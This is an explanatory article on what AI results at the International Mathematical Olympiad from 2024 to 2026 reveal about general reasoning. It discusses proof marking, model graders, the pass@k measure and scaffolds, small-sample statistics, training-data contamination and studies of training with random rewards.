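# What olympiad mathematics scores show about general reasoning in AI

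## What an olympiad score is taken to show

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly mathematics contest for school students from around the world. AI developers also use its problems to test how well their systems reason. AI systems reached a silver-medal score in 2024, a gold-medal score in 2025 and full marks in 2026. Some developers and commentators take these results as a sign of a general ability to reason that should carry over to science and practical problems. Sceptics reply that a system could earn the same marks by remembering similar problems, or by applying well-practised methods in a field where every problem has a short solution that somebody already knows.

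### The contest

Each country sends up to six contestants, all under 20 and not yet at university. The 2026 contest, in Shanghai, drew 666 contestants in 117 teams, according to the MAA's *Team USA Takes Second Place at 67th IMO* (2026). Under the IMO's *General Regulations*, they sit two papers on consecutive days, with three problems and four and a half hours each day. They may bring pens, rulers and compasses, but no books, calculators or computers. The problems come from algebra, geometry, number theory (the study of whole numbers) and combinatorics (the study of counting and arranging things), and require no university mathematics. Contestants must write a proof for each problem, an argument that establishes the result in every possible case. Markers give each proof a whole number from 0 to 7, so a perfect total is 42. A correct final answer without a proof earns one mark at most, as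 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, explained shortly before the 2025 contest.

A contestant's medal depends on how the other contestants did. No more than half of them may receive one unless two thirds of the jury, which consists of the national team leaders, votes for more. Gold, silver and bronze are awarded in a ratio of roughly 1:2:3, so gold goes to about the top twelfth. In 2026 the jury went above half, awarding 55 gold medals, 105 silver and 189 bronze (Myers, *Analysis of IMO medal boundary choices*, 2026). The gold cutoff varies a good deal with the difficulty of the papers. It was 24 points in 2021 and 35 in 2025 (IMO, *Results*), and 29 in 2026 (British Mathematical Olympiad, *IMO 2026 results*, 2026). One member of the British team won gold in 2026 with four complete solutions and a single mark on a fifth problem.

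"Gold-medal level" is a loose description of an AI system because the cutoff for gold changes from year to year. Google DeepMind's 28 points in 2024 fell one short of gold, but would have earned gold in 2021 with four points to spare. Epoch AI has also pointed out that people and AI systems find problems hard for different reasons. An exam that suits machines but troubles students will have a low cutoff and make gold easy for an AI, and readers can't tell from the medal alone that this has happened.

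The organisers also try to keep out problems that anyone has met before. Countries propose the problems, which must be new and not have appeared in any other competition. A committee in the host country draws up a shortlist, and the jury picks six problems from it. Team leaders must tell the jury if they find that their team or its trainers already know a shortlisted problem. The shortlist stays secret until the end of the following year's contest. These rules suit human students, but Epoch AI pointed out that the trick behind a problem may appear in a specialist journal article, which hardly any student would have read and a language model may well have been trained on.

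Each day's paper usually runs from an easy problem to a hard one, so Problems 1 and 4 tend to be the easiest and Problems 3 and 6 the hardest. Most school students could not solve even the easy ones. For finer comparisons, people often use the MOHS ratings of Evan Chen, a coach of the US team. These record one expert's opinion of how hard a problem is for humans, from about 5 for the easiest to 50 for the hardest. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) used them to examine the 2025 paper, on which Problems 1 to 5 rated 5, 20, 25, 15 and 15, and Problem 6 rated 50. This spread was unusual, because only one earlier paper since 2000 had five problems rated 25 or lower, and the 2025 paper had no problems between "medium" and "brutal".

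AI developers treat the IMO as the highest level in a series of contests. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is a lower level, a three-hour paper of 15 questions, each with a whole number from 0 to 999 as its answer. A computer can mark it instantly, so it is a convenient final-answer benchmark, meaning a test that checks only the number or formula at the end. The next level up is the USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), which has the same format as the IMO and is nearly as hard. It is a proof-based benchmark, meaning that it asks for proofs and somebody has to read and judge the whole argument.

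Results on final-answer tests and proof tests can differ widely. *MathArena* (2025), a project that tests models on newly released contests, found that the best public models of that year did better than the top 1% of human participants on the contests it covered. On the proofs of the 2025 IMO, the models it tested scored below 40%. These scores are now out of date, but they are a reason not to assume that success on the AIME predicts success at proofs.

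### The record from 2024 to 2026

The 2024 result came from two specialised systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, which together solved four of the six problems. Google DeepMind (2025) gives their score as 28 points. Experts first had to translate the problems into formal languages that a computer can check, and the systems then ran for two to three days.

A year later, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced a score of 35 points, exactly the gold cutoff. This time the systems were general language models, the kind behind chatbots. Both solved Problems 1 to 5 and failed on Problem 6, while five human contestants got full marks. Google DeepMind reports that its model worked from the official wording of the problems, wrote its proofs in ordinary mathematical prose and finished within the contestants' time limit.

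The two results had different standing. Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) reported that Google entered by arrangement with the IMO, whose coordinators (the markers who settle official scores) graded its proofs, while OpenAI ran its own test. Three former IMO medallists independently marked each of OpenAI's proofs, according to an OpenAI researcher quoted by SpaceDaily.

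Official marking has limits too. The IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed Google's 35 points but also said that the organisation "cannot validate the methods", according to Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*. He meant the amount of computing, any human involvement, and whether a second run would give the same result. The marks cover only the written proofs, and readers have to take the company's word for how they were produced. *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator*, an online post by a marker who was sceptical even about the marks, describes company representatives carrying laptops around the closing party and asking coordinators to judge AI solutions on the spot, without the discussion that settles a student's score. The post is one person's account and names no company.

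In July 2026, two companies announced perfect AI scores at the IMO. Xiaohongshu, the Chinese company behind the social network RedNote, announced 42 points for its model dots-note-3.0, and Huawei announced full marks for its system Celia in the same week. *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) describes Xiaohongshu's result as the first perfect AI score at the contest. Only seven of the 666 human contestants scored full marks. According to an AFP report in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, both companies received the problems after the students had finished and had to submit their solutions within a set time. It was Xiaohongshu that explicitly said the IMO's organisers did the grading. The IMO's *News* page listed no announcement of AI scores between the closing ceremony and 24 July.

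Other perfect scores came from tests outside the contest. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 reports 42 out of 42. A panel of three AI models judged four solutions to each problem, and human experts then checked one solution per problem. Deedy Das, a technology investor, tried the questions on four models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI, and announced on LinkedIn that each had scored 42. An investor's post is much weaker evidence than an official mark. Still, so many separate tests gave the same result that there is little reason to doubt that the leading models could solve a whole IMO paper by the summer of 2026. The total score is therefore no longer useful for ranking them.

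### How a language model comes by its skill

What an olympiad score shows depends partly on how the system was trained. A language model is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. In the first stage of training, developers have it predict the next word, or piece of a word, throughout a very large body of text. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the numbers slightly to make the correct continuations more probable. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic lists as training data public text from the internet, public and private datasets, and material generated by other models. A collection that large probably contains many olympiad problems with their solutions, as well as the textbooks and forum threads from which students learn the standard methods.

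Reinforcement learning rewards a model for being right, which text prediction alone does not do. The model attempts a problem many times, the attempts are scored, and the algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make whatever led to the successful attempts more likely. Researchers call the reward verifiable when the score is automatic, because an answer matches or a proof passes a check. Mathematics offers many problems that are easy to score this way. When Epoch AI surveyed the field in mid-2025, this training relied heavily on problems with short answers, which Epoch saw as one reason models still lagged at proofs.

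A model has been trained on far more text and practice problems than any student could work through. This is not cheating, but it leaves open what the model draws on when it solves a problem.

### From a score to general reasoning

Alexander Wei, who worked on OpenAI's 2025 result, told Scientific American that the team had avoided techniques that work only for mathematics because it wanted its methods to be useful in other fields as well. The inference from a score to general reasoning has three steps. A high score is taken to show that the system is good at contest problems it has not met before. That skill is taken to show mathematical creativity, the ability to find a construction, a concept or a line of argument that the known methods for that type of problem do not supply. Creativity is then taken to show general reasoning, the ability to work out what to do in unfamiliar tasks of many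 kinds, including tasks where nobody has stated the rules or the goal.

The argument has some support when applied to people. By Epoch AI's count, at least a third of the winners of the Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics, won IMO medals in their youth. Two of the four winners in 2026, Yu Deng and Jacob Tsimerman, had won IMO gold. This record is a reason to take the contest seriously as a test, but it doesn't prove that the contest measures creativity, since most IMO medallists never come close to winning a Fields Medal.

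Whether the record carries over to machines is a question of construct validity, the psychologists' term for whether a test measures what people say it measures. A hard, fair and carefully marked test can still lack it, and a test can be valid for one population and invalid for another. Among children, for example, good spelling tends to go with wide reading because of how children learn to spell. A spell-checker would get full marks on a spelling test, but its score would not be evidence of wide reading. Similarly, the link between olympiad marks and wider ability in people may depend on how people become good at olympiads, with limited memory and a few years of practice.

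In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, distinguished skill at a task from intelligence, which he defined as how efficiently a system acquires new skills over a range of tasks. Judging that efficiency requires accounting for the knowledge the system's developers built in, how much experience it has had, and how far the new tasks differ from the old. Chollet argued that with enough built-in knowledge or training data, developers can raise performance on a chosen task as high as they like, yet the system may be no better at anything else. An IMO score measures skill in this sense, so two systems can both score 42 points even if one practised on a thousand problems and the other on ten million.

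Chollet's distinction is useful even to someone who would define intelligence differently, because practice on known tasks helps least with tasks unlike any of them, which is where general reasoning matters most. One can still dispute his definition. A mathematician who needs a proof has no reason to care how much practice went into it, and a system with enough separate skills might do most of what people want from a general reasoner.

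There is also more than one way to arrive at a correct solution, as a very simple sum will show.

- **A memorised answer:** asked for the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to 100, a solver replies 5050 because that number so often follows that question.
- **A recalled technique:** asked for 17 + 20 + 23 + … + 317, a sum it has never met, a solver pairs the first term with the last and the second with the second-to-last, as textbooks teach.
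- **An invention:** a solver who has never come across the pairing trick thinks of it, as legend has it of the young Carl Friedrich Gauss.

The last two cases could produce identical written solutions. They differ in what the solver had seen beforehand, which a marker cannot tell from the solution alone. The boundary between them is also blurred in practice, because much respected mathematics combines known techniques in ways nobody had tried.

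Some of the usual doubts about olympiad scores, those about marking and memorised answers, concern whether a high score shows skill at new problems. If the markers missed gaps in a proof, or the developer submitted the best of many attempts, the score overstates what the system can do reliably. If the training data contained a test problem, its solution or a near copy (known as contamination), the model may have produced a flawless proof from memory. Researchers can look for this by changing a known problem slightly and seeing whether the model still solves it.

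Even if the problems were new and the marking was sound, the system may have solved them by recognising each type of problem and applying the matching method. The score would then be evidence of real skill, but not of creativity. Epoch AI made a similar argument about the 2025 gold medals. In its view, the five solved problems required nothing that earlier models had not already done, and the one problem that did require creativity was so hard that failing it also showed little. Epoch AI had said before the contest that the colour of a medal would not settle the question, and that someone would have to examine the individual problems and the AI solutions.

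A system that is creative in mathematics may still not reason well in general. The solver of a contest problem knows that a solution exists, and the solution fits on a few pages and can be checked by a competent reader. Few problems outside mathematics are like this. Epoch AI was fairly hopeful, and thought creative solutions would suggest progress towards wider usefulness because they would show a system going beyond what its training had covered. Whether wider usefulness follows has to be tested outside mathematics, and one early comparison is discouraging. Claude Opus 5, which scored 42 out of 42 on olympiad problems, scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the player has to discover.

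These doubts, even if correct, would only weaken an olympiad score as evidence of general reasoning. They would not prove that a system lacks this ability, and evidence for it may come from elsewhere. For instance, if an AI proved a result that professional mathematicians had tried and failed to prove, that would be direct evidence about its creativity, regardless of what olympiad scores show.

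## What the marking counts, and what it leaves out

A contest score depends on the solver, what the marker checks, how many attempts went into each submission, and which problems are on the paper. The last three can each make an AI system look like a better reasoner than it is, even if it has never seen the problems before.

### Answers without proofs

On a final-answer benchmark, a solver gets full credit for the right answer however it arrived there. One way is to try small cases and guess that the pattern continues. Problem 5 of the 2025 USAMO asks for which positive whole numbers k the expression

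(C(n,0)^k + C(n,1)^k + … + C(n,n)^k) / (n + 1)

is a whole number for every positive whole number n, where C(n,i) is the number of ways to choose i things from n. For n = 2 the expression equals (1 + 2^k + 1)/3, which is whole only when k is even. One line of arithmetic has ruled out every odd k. A solver could then try k = 2 with a few more values of n, see nothing go wrong, and answer "all even k". That is correct. Nearly all the difficulty lies in proving that no even k ever fails, and a final-answer test doesn't ask for the proof.

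Contest answers also tend to be tidy, so a solver with a few candidates left can pick the one that looks most natural.

Guessing an answer from small cases doesn't always work. Problem 6 of the 2025 IMO asks for the smallest number of rectangular tiles that can be placed on a 2025 × 2025 grid so that each row and each column has exactly one uncovered square. For grids of side 1, 2 and 3 the answers are 0, 2 and 4, which suggests 2n − 2, or 4048 for the full grid. But the pattern breaks at side 4, where five tiles are enough, and the answer for the full grid is 2112. No language model received any partial credit on the problem, so Epoch AI inferred that none had found the answer.

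*Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tested how far success at final answers carried over to proofs. The leading models of the time rivalled top students on contests with numerical answers. In March 2025, the team gave them the six USAMO problems within hours of their release, and each model tried each problem four times. Two of the four judges marked each problem independently. All four had been in a national IMO team or in the last stage of selection for one. Out of 42 points, OpenAI's o3-mini averaged 0.9, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 2.0 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 10.3. The best model the team added later, an updated DeepSeek-R1, averaged 12.6.

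Many of the errors seemed to come from training on short-answer problems. Models checked a few small cases and asserted the general result. One model, QwQ, found that all even k satisfy Problem 5, but its reasoning then became confused and it boxed the single number 2 as its final answer. Petrov and colleagues blamed training that rewards a model for one clearly marked answer. They noted that students usually know whether they have solved a problem, whereas the models almost always claimed to have done so.

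The gap was still wide later that year. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) introduced IMO-Bench, a set of tests from Google DeepMind that includes 400 olympiad problems with short answers and 30 advanced problems that require proofs. Software checked the short answers, and human experts marked the proofs.

| Model | Short answers | Advanced proofs |
|---|---|---|
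| Gemini Deep Think (the IMO gold version) | 80.0% | 65.7% |
| Grok 4 | 73.1% | 18.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.2% | 17.6% |
| GPT-5 | 65.6% | 20.0% |
| o3 | 61.1% | 20.5% |

The best proof score from outside Google was 23.3%, by Grok 4 Heavy, a more powerful version of Grok 4. Among the other models, a higher answer score did not predict a higher proof score, since o3 had the lowest answer score in the table but beat Grok 4 on proofs. The two sets contain different problems, though, so part of the drop may only mean that the proof problems were harder. *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), a collection of more than 5,000 AI-written proofs with human verdicts, allows a cleaner comparison because it includes proofs for problems that also have final answers. When a correct proof was also required, Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 8% of its final-answer accuracy and o3 lost almost 30%.

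This objection is now out of date for the strongest models. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), the follow-up paper to *MathArena*, reports the results of a repeat of the USAMO test in 2026. GPT-5.4 scored 95.2% and GPT-5.5 scored 98.2% for complete written proofs, or about 40 and 41 points out of 42. But Claude Opus 4.6 scored 78.3% on MathArena's final-answer problems and only 47.0% on the USAMO, so an answer score was still a poor guide to what a given model could prove.

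### When models mark the proofs

Expert markers are scarce and slow, so many published proof scores rest partly on marks given by AI models. Early attempts went badly. When Petrov's team gave o3-mini a marking scheme and a correct solution, it awarded its own USAMO proofs 19.5 points, while human judges gave them 0.9.

Newer models mark much better. For the 2026 USAMO, the MathArena team had a panel of three models mark every solution, then reviewed them all by hand. For the three models compared, the panel's totals were within one percentage point of the final human-checked scores. Single judges were less dependable. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave its own proofs 85.7%, compared with a reviewed score of 74.4%, and Claude Opus 4.6 gave its own 58.9%, compared with 47.0%.

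Subtle errors are still hard to catch. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted mistakes, such as a lemma applied without justification, in correct USAMO solutions to produce 48 solutions of varying quality. Two human experts gave the same mark 58% of the time and came within a point of each other 85% of the time. None of the 20 models tested agreed with the experts as closely as the experts agreed with each other.

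*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes NVIDIA's entry at the 2026 IMO, a system built on the company's Nemotron models. The system's internal checker and a separate panel of models both scored its submissions at roughly 32 points, and the official graders gave 30. The whole difference came from Problems 3 and 6, where the official graders gave one point each and the models gave more. Model graders may therefore be good enough for a rough total but still be wrong about the hard problems, which matter most to a claim about reasoning.

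### Many attempts behind one submission

A student hands in one script. A developer can have a model write a hundred solutions to a problem and then submit one of them, or report that at least one was right. The chance that at least one of k attempts is correct is known as pass@k. To estimate it, researchers generate n attempts, where n is at least k, and count the correct ones, c. There are C(n,k) ways to pick k of the attempts, and C(n−c,k) of these picks contain only wrong solutions. The estimate is therefore

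pass@k = 1 − C(n−c,k) / C(n,k).

Suppose that 5 of 100 attempts are correct. For k = 1 the formula gives 1 − 95/100, or 5%. For k = 32 it gives

1 − (68 × 67 × 66 × 65 × 64) / (100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96) ≈ 86%.

This estimator is unbiased, meaning its average over many repetitions of the experiment would equal the true value. The more obvious shortcut, 1 − 0.95^32, gives 81% here and is too low on average.

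A developer could truthfully report either 5% or 86% for the same model. The higher figure assumes that somebody recognises the correct solution. On a final-answer test, a marker can do that by checking each attempt against the answer key. In a contest, the system has to choose which attempt to submit, and if it chose at random among 32 it would still succeed only 5% of the time. To do better, it has to tell a complete proof from one with a hidden gap. This is a mathematical skill in its own right, and students use it whenever they cross out a false start.

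*MathArena* used this kind of selection on the 2025 IMO. Each model wrote 32 proofs per problem, then judged them in pairs, as in a knockout tournament, until one was left for the human markers. GPT-5 did best, averaging 16 points. One judge's informal estimate, from looking through some of the unselected proofs, was that the models would have scored below 10% without selection. The same judge noticed that some rejected proofs read more coherently than the winners but contained more factual errors, which suggests that the models were selecting for more than polish. But models are significantly worse at finding errors in their own proofs, according to an account of the Open Proof Corpus results in *The Mathematician's Assistant* (2025).

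A scaffold goes further than selection. It is software around a model that makes it try repeatedly, criticise its drafts and choose among them. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, built one that works as follows:

1. The model writes a solution, with instructions to value rigour over reaching an answer.
2. It reviews and improves its draft. Gemini 2.5 Pro almost always used up its whole allowance of 32,768 tokens (words or pieces of words) on the first draft, so this step also gives it room to continue.
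3. The model, now instructed to act as a marker, goes through the solution line by line and lists critical errors and gaps in justification.
4. It can check this list and delete complaints that were mistaken.
5. It revises the solution, and the scaffold returns to step 3.

The scaffold accepts a solution only after it passes the check five times. Using Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 or GPT-5, it solved five of the six IMO 2025 problems. With MathArena's best-of-32 method, Gemini 2.5 Pro had earned 32% of the marks and GPT-5 38%. Huang and Yang concluded that the models already had the ability and needed a method to bring it out.

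Epoch AI pointed out that nobody had independently verified the original result with Gemini. Later tests by others support the method, but the size of the benefit varies. On a 2025 contest for university students, MathArena measured 94.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro with the scaffold and 57.7% without it. On the advanced proofs of IMO-Bench, Luong and colleagues measured 24.8% with it and 17.6% without it.

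A submission can take a very large amount of computation. In NVIDIA's 2026 entry, three versions of Nemotron wrote 384 first attempts at each problem. Two of the versions then judged each proof eight times apiece, and the system accepted a proof only if all 16 verdicts were favourable. Otherwise it revised the best candidates, making 192 new attempts per round. A final panel graded each finalist 48 times. The run produced about 2.3 billion tokens and took 4,800 hours of processor time, spread over many chips. The entry scored 30 points, one above the gold cutoff.

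Extra attempts have limits, however. Moshkov and colleagues found that doubling the attempts of a single version of the model added little, but a second version solved problems that the first could not. When they kept the system running after the deadline, it improved its solution to Problem 6, which independent mathematicians thought worth 4 points, but made no progress on Problem 3.

*AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) compares the same models in different scaffolds on the 2026 IMO. GLM 5.2 scored 20.7 points in its developer's own coding agent and 32.0 in the AutoFyn scaffold, which put it past the gold cutoff. The stronger GPT-5.6 Sol gained only 2.0 points, and Claude Fable 5 solved every problem in both scaffolds. A score obtained in a scaffold therefore measures the model and scaffold together, and a weaker model's medal can depend on which scaffold it uses.

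The best evidence that leading models no longer need this help is the IMO 2026 test in which Claude Opus 5 scored 42. Anthropic gave the model no tools or scaffold and limited each attempt to 256,000 tokens. The model produced four solutions per problem. A solution counted as correct only if all three AI judges agreed, and all 24 passed. Human experts marked the first solution to each problem and gave all six full marks. That choice of solutions was fixed in advance, so Anthropic could not have shown the experts only the best ones.

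The evidence has some flaws. At least one attempt ran out of tokens, and Anthropic had the model try again with less thinking. Two of the three AI judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, had marked too generously on the USAMO, so the 18 solutions that no person marked are weaker evidence than the other six. Even without those 18, the model produced a complete proof for every problem, and nobody selected among its attempts. The limit of 256,000 tokens allows a book's worth of working, enough for a model to start over many times, but the model does the drafting, checking and discarding itself, while Huang and Yang needed a scaffold for that.

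### Six problems are a small sample

A system that solves a whole IMO paper might have been lucky in which six problems came up. Suppose that a system would solve some fixed share of all the problems that organisers might set. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of shares that are reasonably compatible with the result. For small samples, statisticians often use Wilson's formula,

(p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1−p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

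where p is the observed share, n is the number of problems and z is 1.96. Five problems out of six give an interval from about 44% to 97%. Six out of six give 61% to 100%. The two ranges overlap so much that going from five solved problems in 2025 to six in 2026 would not, by itself, prove that AI systems had improved.

The formula treats the problems as random draws of equal difficulty, but the IMO deliberately mixes easy and hard ones, so the figures are only a rough guide. Running a model on the same paper several times measures how reliably it solves those problems, but only new problems can show how it would do on another paper. Counting Claude Opus 5's 24 solutions as 24 independent successes would raise the lower limit from 61% to 86%, even though they are all solutions to the same six problems.

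Besides the USAMO scores, *Beyond Benchmarks* reports that a DeepSeek model in a scaffold scored 86% on the 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam, a contest for undergraduates. That score would have placed it among the top three human participants. These results come from different models, so one can't simply add them up, but high scores on so many contests are unlikely to be due to a lucky choice of problems. The MathArena team uses proof contests to track the progress of the field as a whole and considers them too small to compare models reliably.

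### A cutoff set by students

Medal colour adds another source of error because the cutoff depends on the students' results. In 2025, full marks on the five easier problems were exactly enough for gold. A middling system that made no mistakes would therefore have won gold, as would a much stronger one that still could not solve Problem 6.

Comparing medals across years can mislead. In 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved a problem that Evan Chen rated 40 on the MOHS difficulty scale, and the system it was part of won silver. The systems that won gold in 2025 solved no problem rated above 25. Epoch AI noted that Google's Deep Think had solved a USAMO problem rated 30 two months before the 2025 IMO.

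Human difficulty ratings do not reliably predict which problems AI models will struggle with. Chen rated Problem 1 of the 2025 IMO the easiest on the paper and Problem 3 the second hardest, but in MathArena's tests Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 1.0 point out of 7 on Problem 1 and 5.0 on Problem 3. Problem 1 concerns lines that cover a triangle of points, and a person can see that removing a line along one side leaves a smaller triangle of the same kind. Chen's solution covers this step in one sentence. Google's and OpenAI's models used paragraphs of algebra, which Epoch AI attributed to a lack of spatial intuition. Problem 3 can be solved by substituting well-chosen numbers into a formula, which language models had long been good at.

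Epoch AI still saw the 2025 medals as a real achievement in reliability. The two companies' models had one submission per problem and no program that could check proofs written in ordinary prose, yet they produced five proofs without a logical gap. The full marks of 2026 are stronger evidence because they don't depend on a cutoff. A system with 42 points has solved every problem, including the ones hardest for students or for machines. In 2026 that included Problem 3, which none of the eighteen runs of weaker models in the *AutoFyn Technical Report* solved.

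## Problems and answers already seen in training

A solution is poor evidence of reasoning if it was in the model's training data, even if it is complete, correctly marked and the system's only attempt. This problem, called contamination, is an old objection to AI mathematics scores, and for several popular tests the objection is justified. Whether it also undermines the IMO results depends mostly on how new the problems were when the models attempted them.

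### How a contest problem reaches a model

Soon after a contest, people post the problems and solutions on forums such as Art of Problem Solving. Enthusiasts and researchers then copy them into larger collections. One public dataset, NuminaMath, contains 860,000 competition problems with solutions. Some GitHub repositories store AI benchmark problems next to the official answers. A developer who gathers pretraining text from the whole web will pick up much of this without trying to.

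Test problems can also enter training later, during fine-tuning, because the worked examples developers use may include them. Reinforcement learning needs only a question and its final answer, so a model can become good at a test problem without seeing a written solution. *MathArena* also describes an indirect route, in which a developer tries several versions of a model on a benchmark and keeps the one that scores best. The benchmark has then influenced the model even if none of its text was in the training data.

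The simplest case is an exact copy of a contest problem in the training data. A paraphrase or translation reveals just as much but is harder to find. There are also near-duplicates, which someone wrote independently, perhaps before the contest took place. Several problems on the February 2025 AIME had near-duplicates. The first problem asks for the sum of all bases b > 9 in which the number written 17 divides the number written 97, which means that b + 7 divides 9b + 7. Since 9(b + 7) − (9b + 7) = 56, b + 7 has to divide 56, which leaves b = 21 and b = 49, and the answer is 70. A Quora user had already asked in which bases b + 7 divides 9b + 7. Anyone who had read a good reply needed only to translate the notation and add two numbers.

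The MathArena team looked for more cases with an AI search tool and found similar problems online for eight of the 30 AIME problems and one of the 30 from that year's Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT). Some matches were looser. For a problem about eight-digit numbers that use each of the digits 1 to 8 once, the team found a question about five-digit numbers and the digits 1 to 5. Most of the affected problems were easy, and the team judged that they did not change the overall results.

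### Searching the training text

A developer can search its own training data for the test problems, which outsiders usually can't do. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5 describes three filters:

- The first removes documents that contain five or more exact question-and-answer pairs from a test.
- The second breaks documents and tests into overlapping runs of 20 tokens, and removes a document if more than 40% of its runs match a test.
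- The third looks for "canary strings", distinctive sequences of characters that some test authors add to their files so that developers can find and exclude them.

All three depend on the wording. Changing one token in every twenty would leave no run of 20 intact, and a translation would share almost nothing with the original. Canary strings disappear when someone copies a problem without them.

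Claude Opus 4.5 gave the correct answer to an AIME problem even though its written working didn't lead to it. The problem asked for the probability that a random set of divisors of 2025 has 2025 as its least common multiple. The answer had to be the numerator plus the denominator in lowest terms. The model correctly counted 27,904 suitable sets out of 32,768, but then subtracted one for the empty set, which its count had already left out. Adding the resulting 27,903 to 32,768 gives 60,671, but the model wrote 237, which is correct because 27,904/32,768 reduces to 109/128. Anthropic suspected memorisation, and when its staff investigated, they found rephrased AIME questions, official solutions and answers written by other models still in the training data.

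Someone grading the proof would have noticed the break in the reasoning, but nobody would notice if the model had memorized the argument as well as the final number.

### Asking a model to finish the question

Outsiders who can't search a model's training data can test the model instead. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first part of a problem and let them continue. Given only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B completed the original question, which asks when 2^24 is a perfect nth power, and gave the correct answer, 7. Llama3.1-8B, a model of similar size from Meta, continued with a different question and answered it incorrectly.

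The tests focused on Qwen2.5, a family of open models that the Chinese company Alibaba released in September 2024. The table shows the share of problems for which each model, given the first 60% of the text, completed the rest word for word. MATH-500 is a set of 500 competition problems with short answers, taken from a collection published in 2021. The AMC is the qualifying contest for the AIME for American students. The version of LiveMathBench tested here dates from May 2025.

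| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The drop to zero on tests released after the models is hard to explain unless the models had been exposed to the older tests. Qwen2.5-Math-7B also answered 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 problems correctly, compared with 2.4% for Llama. Even when it saw only the first 40% of each question, it answered 41.2% correctly. According to *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), Qwen's technical report acknowledged possible contamination from the MATH dataset, because the dataset's training and validation sets are so similar.

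The test needs a comparison model because some endings are easy to guess. AIME questions, for example, often end with a stock request to add a numerator and a denominator. Given the first 80% of each AIME 2025 question, Llama completed 10% of the questions exactly and Qwen2.5-Math-7B about 17%, although neither could have seen the exam in training. The test can also miss contamination, since a model that learned a problem from a paraphrase or a translation may be able to reproduce the solution but not the original wording. A positive result shows that the model has memorised the problem, but the model might have been able to solve the full question anyway.

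### Better scores from random rewards

Reinforcement learning is meant to improve a model by rewarding correct answers. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) instead rewarded Qwen2.5-Math-7B at random, and its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 percentage points. Rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1 points, and rewarding only particular wrong answers raised it by 24.1. Llama models and OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, gained little or got worse when rewarded at random or for wrong answers.

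Random rewards can make a model more likely to write what it was already inclined to write, even though good and bad attempts are equally likely to earn them. This happens because the training algorithm limits how far one round of training can move a token's probability, typically to within 20% of where it started. With random rewards, this limit pushes the probability back up on average if it has fallen too far, and back down if it has risen too far. A token that starts at 0.5 has limits of 0.4 and 0.6, so it can be pushed in either direction. A token that starts at 0.85 has a lower limit of 0.68 and an upper limit of 1.02, which no probability can reach, so the limit can only push it up.

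Shao and colleagues think that training with spurious rewards strengthens a useful habit. Qwen2.5-Math often reasons by writing Python code, even though it can't run the code. On MATH-500, its answers were right 60.9% of the time when it wrote code and 28.0% when it didn't. The training raised the share of answers with code from 65% to over 90%.

Wu and colleagues accept the same mechanism but believe that it mainly brings out memorised answers. To test this, they generated random arithmetic expressions with between 1 and 20 steps, which Qwen could not have seen. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 of these problems and tested it on another 300, once with five-step problems and once with ten-step ones. Exact decimals, such as 8586.00036544592 for one five-step expression, were nearly impossible to produce, so an answer close to the right value earned part of the reward. Correct rewards brought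 steady improvement. Random rewards brought small, unstable gains on five-step problems, which faded on ten-step ones, and rewarding wrong answers made the model collapse.

Shao and colleagues' own results partly support the same conclusion. On AIME 2024, random rewards raised accuracy by 10.2 points and correct rewards raised it by 15.3. On AIME 2025, which was newer than any of the models, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

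Some of the original gain may not have been an improvement. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards*, and found that most had understated how well the models did before training, for instance by using a poor prompt or misreading the format of the answers. Graphcore Research's commentary on *Spurious Rewards* gives the starting score as 49.4%, compared with 64.3% when properly measured. Random rewards took the model to 70.8%, which is a gain of 21.4 points from the lower starting score but only 6.5 from the higher one. Wu and colleagues also found that much of the apparent improvement came from the model adapting to the format of the test.

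Contamination can't be the whole explanation, though. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) got gains from random rewards on newly generated arithmetic problems. They used saved versions of OLMo 2 from different points in its training. A version from early in the second main stage of training started at 13.5% and gained 13.7 points on average over 16 runs, while one from the end of the first stage gained only 2.9 points from the same responses and rewards. They also trained a later version on prompts in which random tokens replaced the question. When the prompts kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, the best of 32 runs went from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without it, accuracy never rose above 23%. The highest scores come from the luckiest runs, but none of the runs had a leaked answer for the model to remember.

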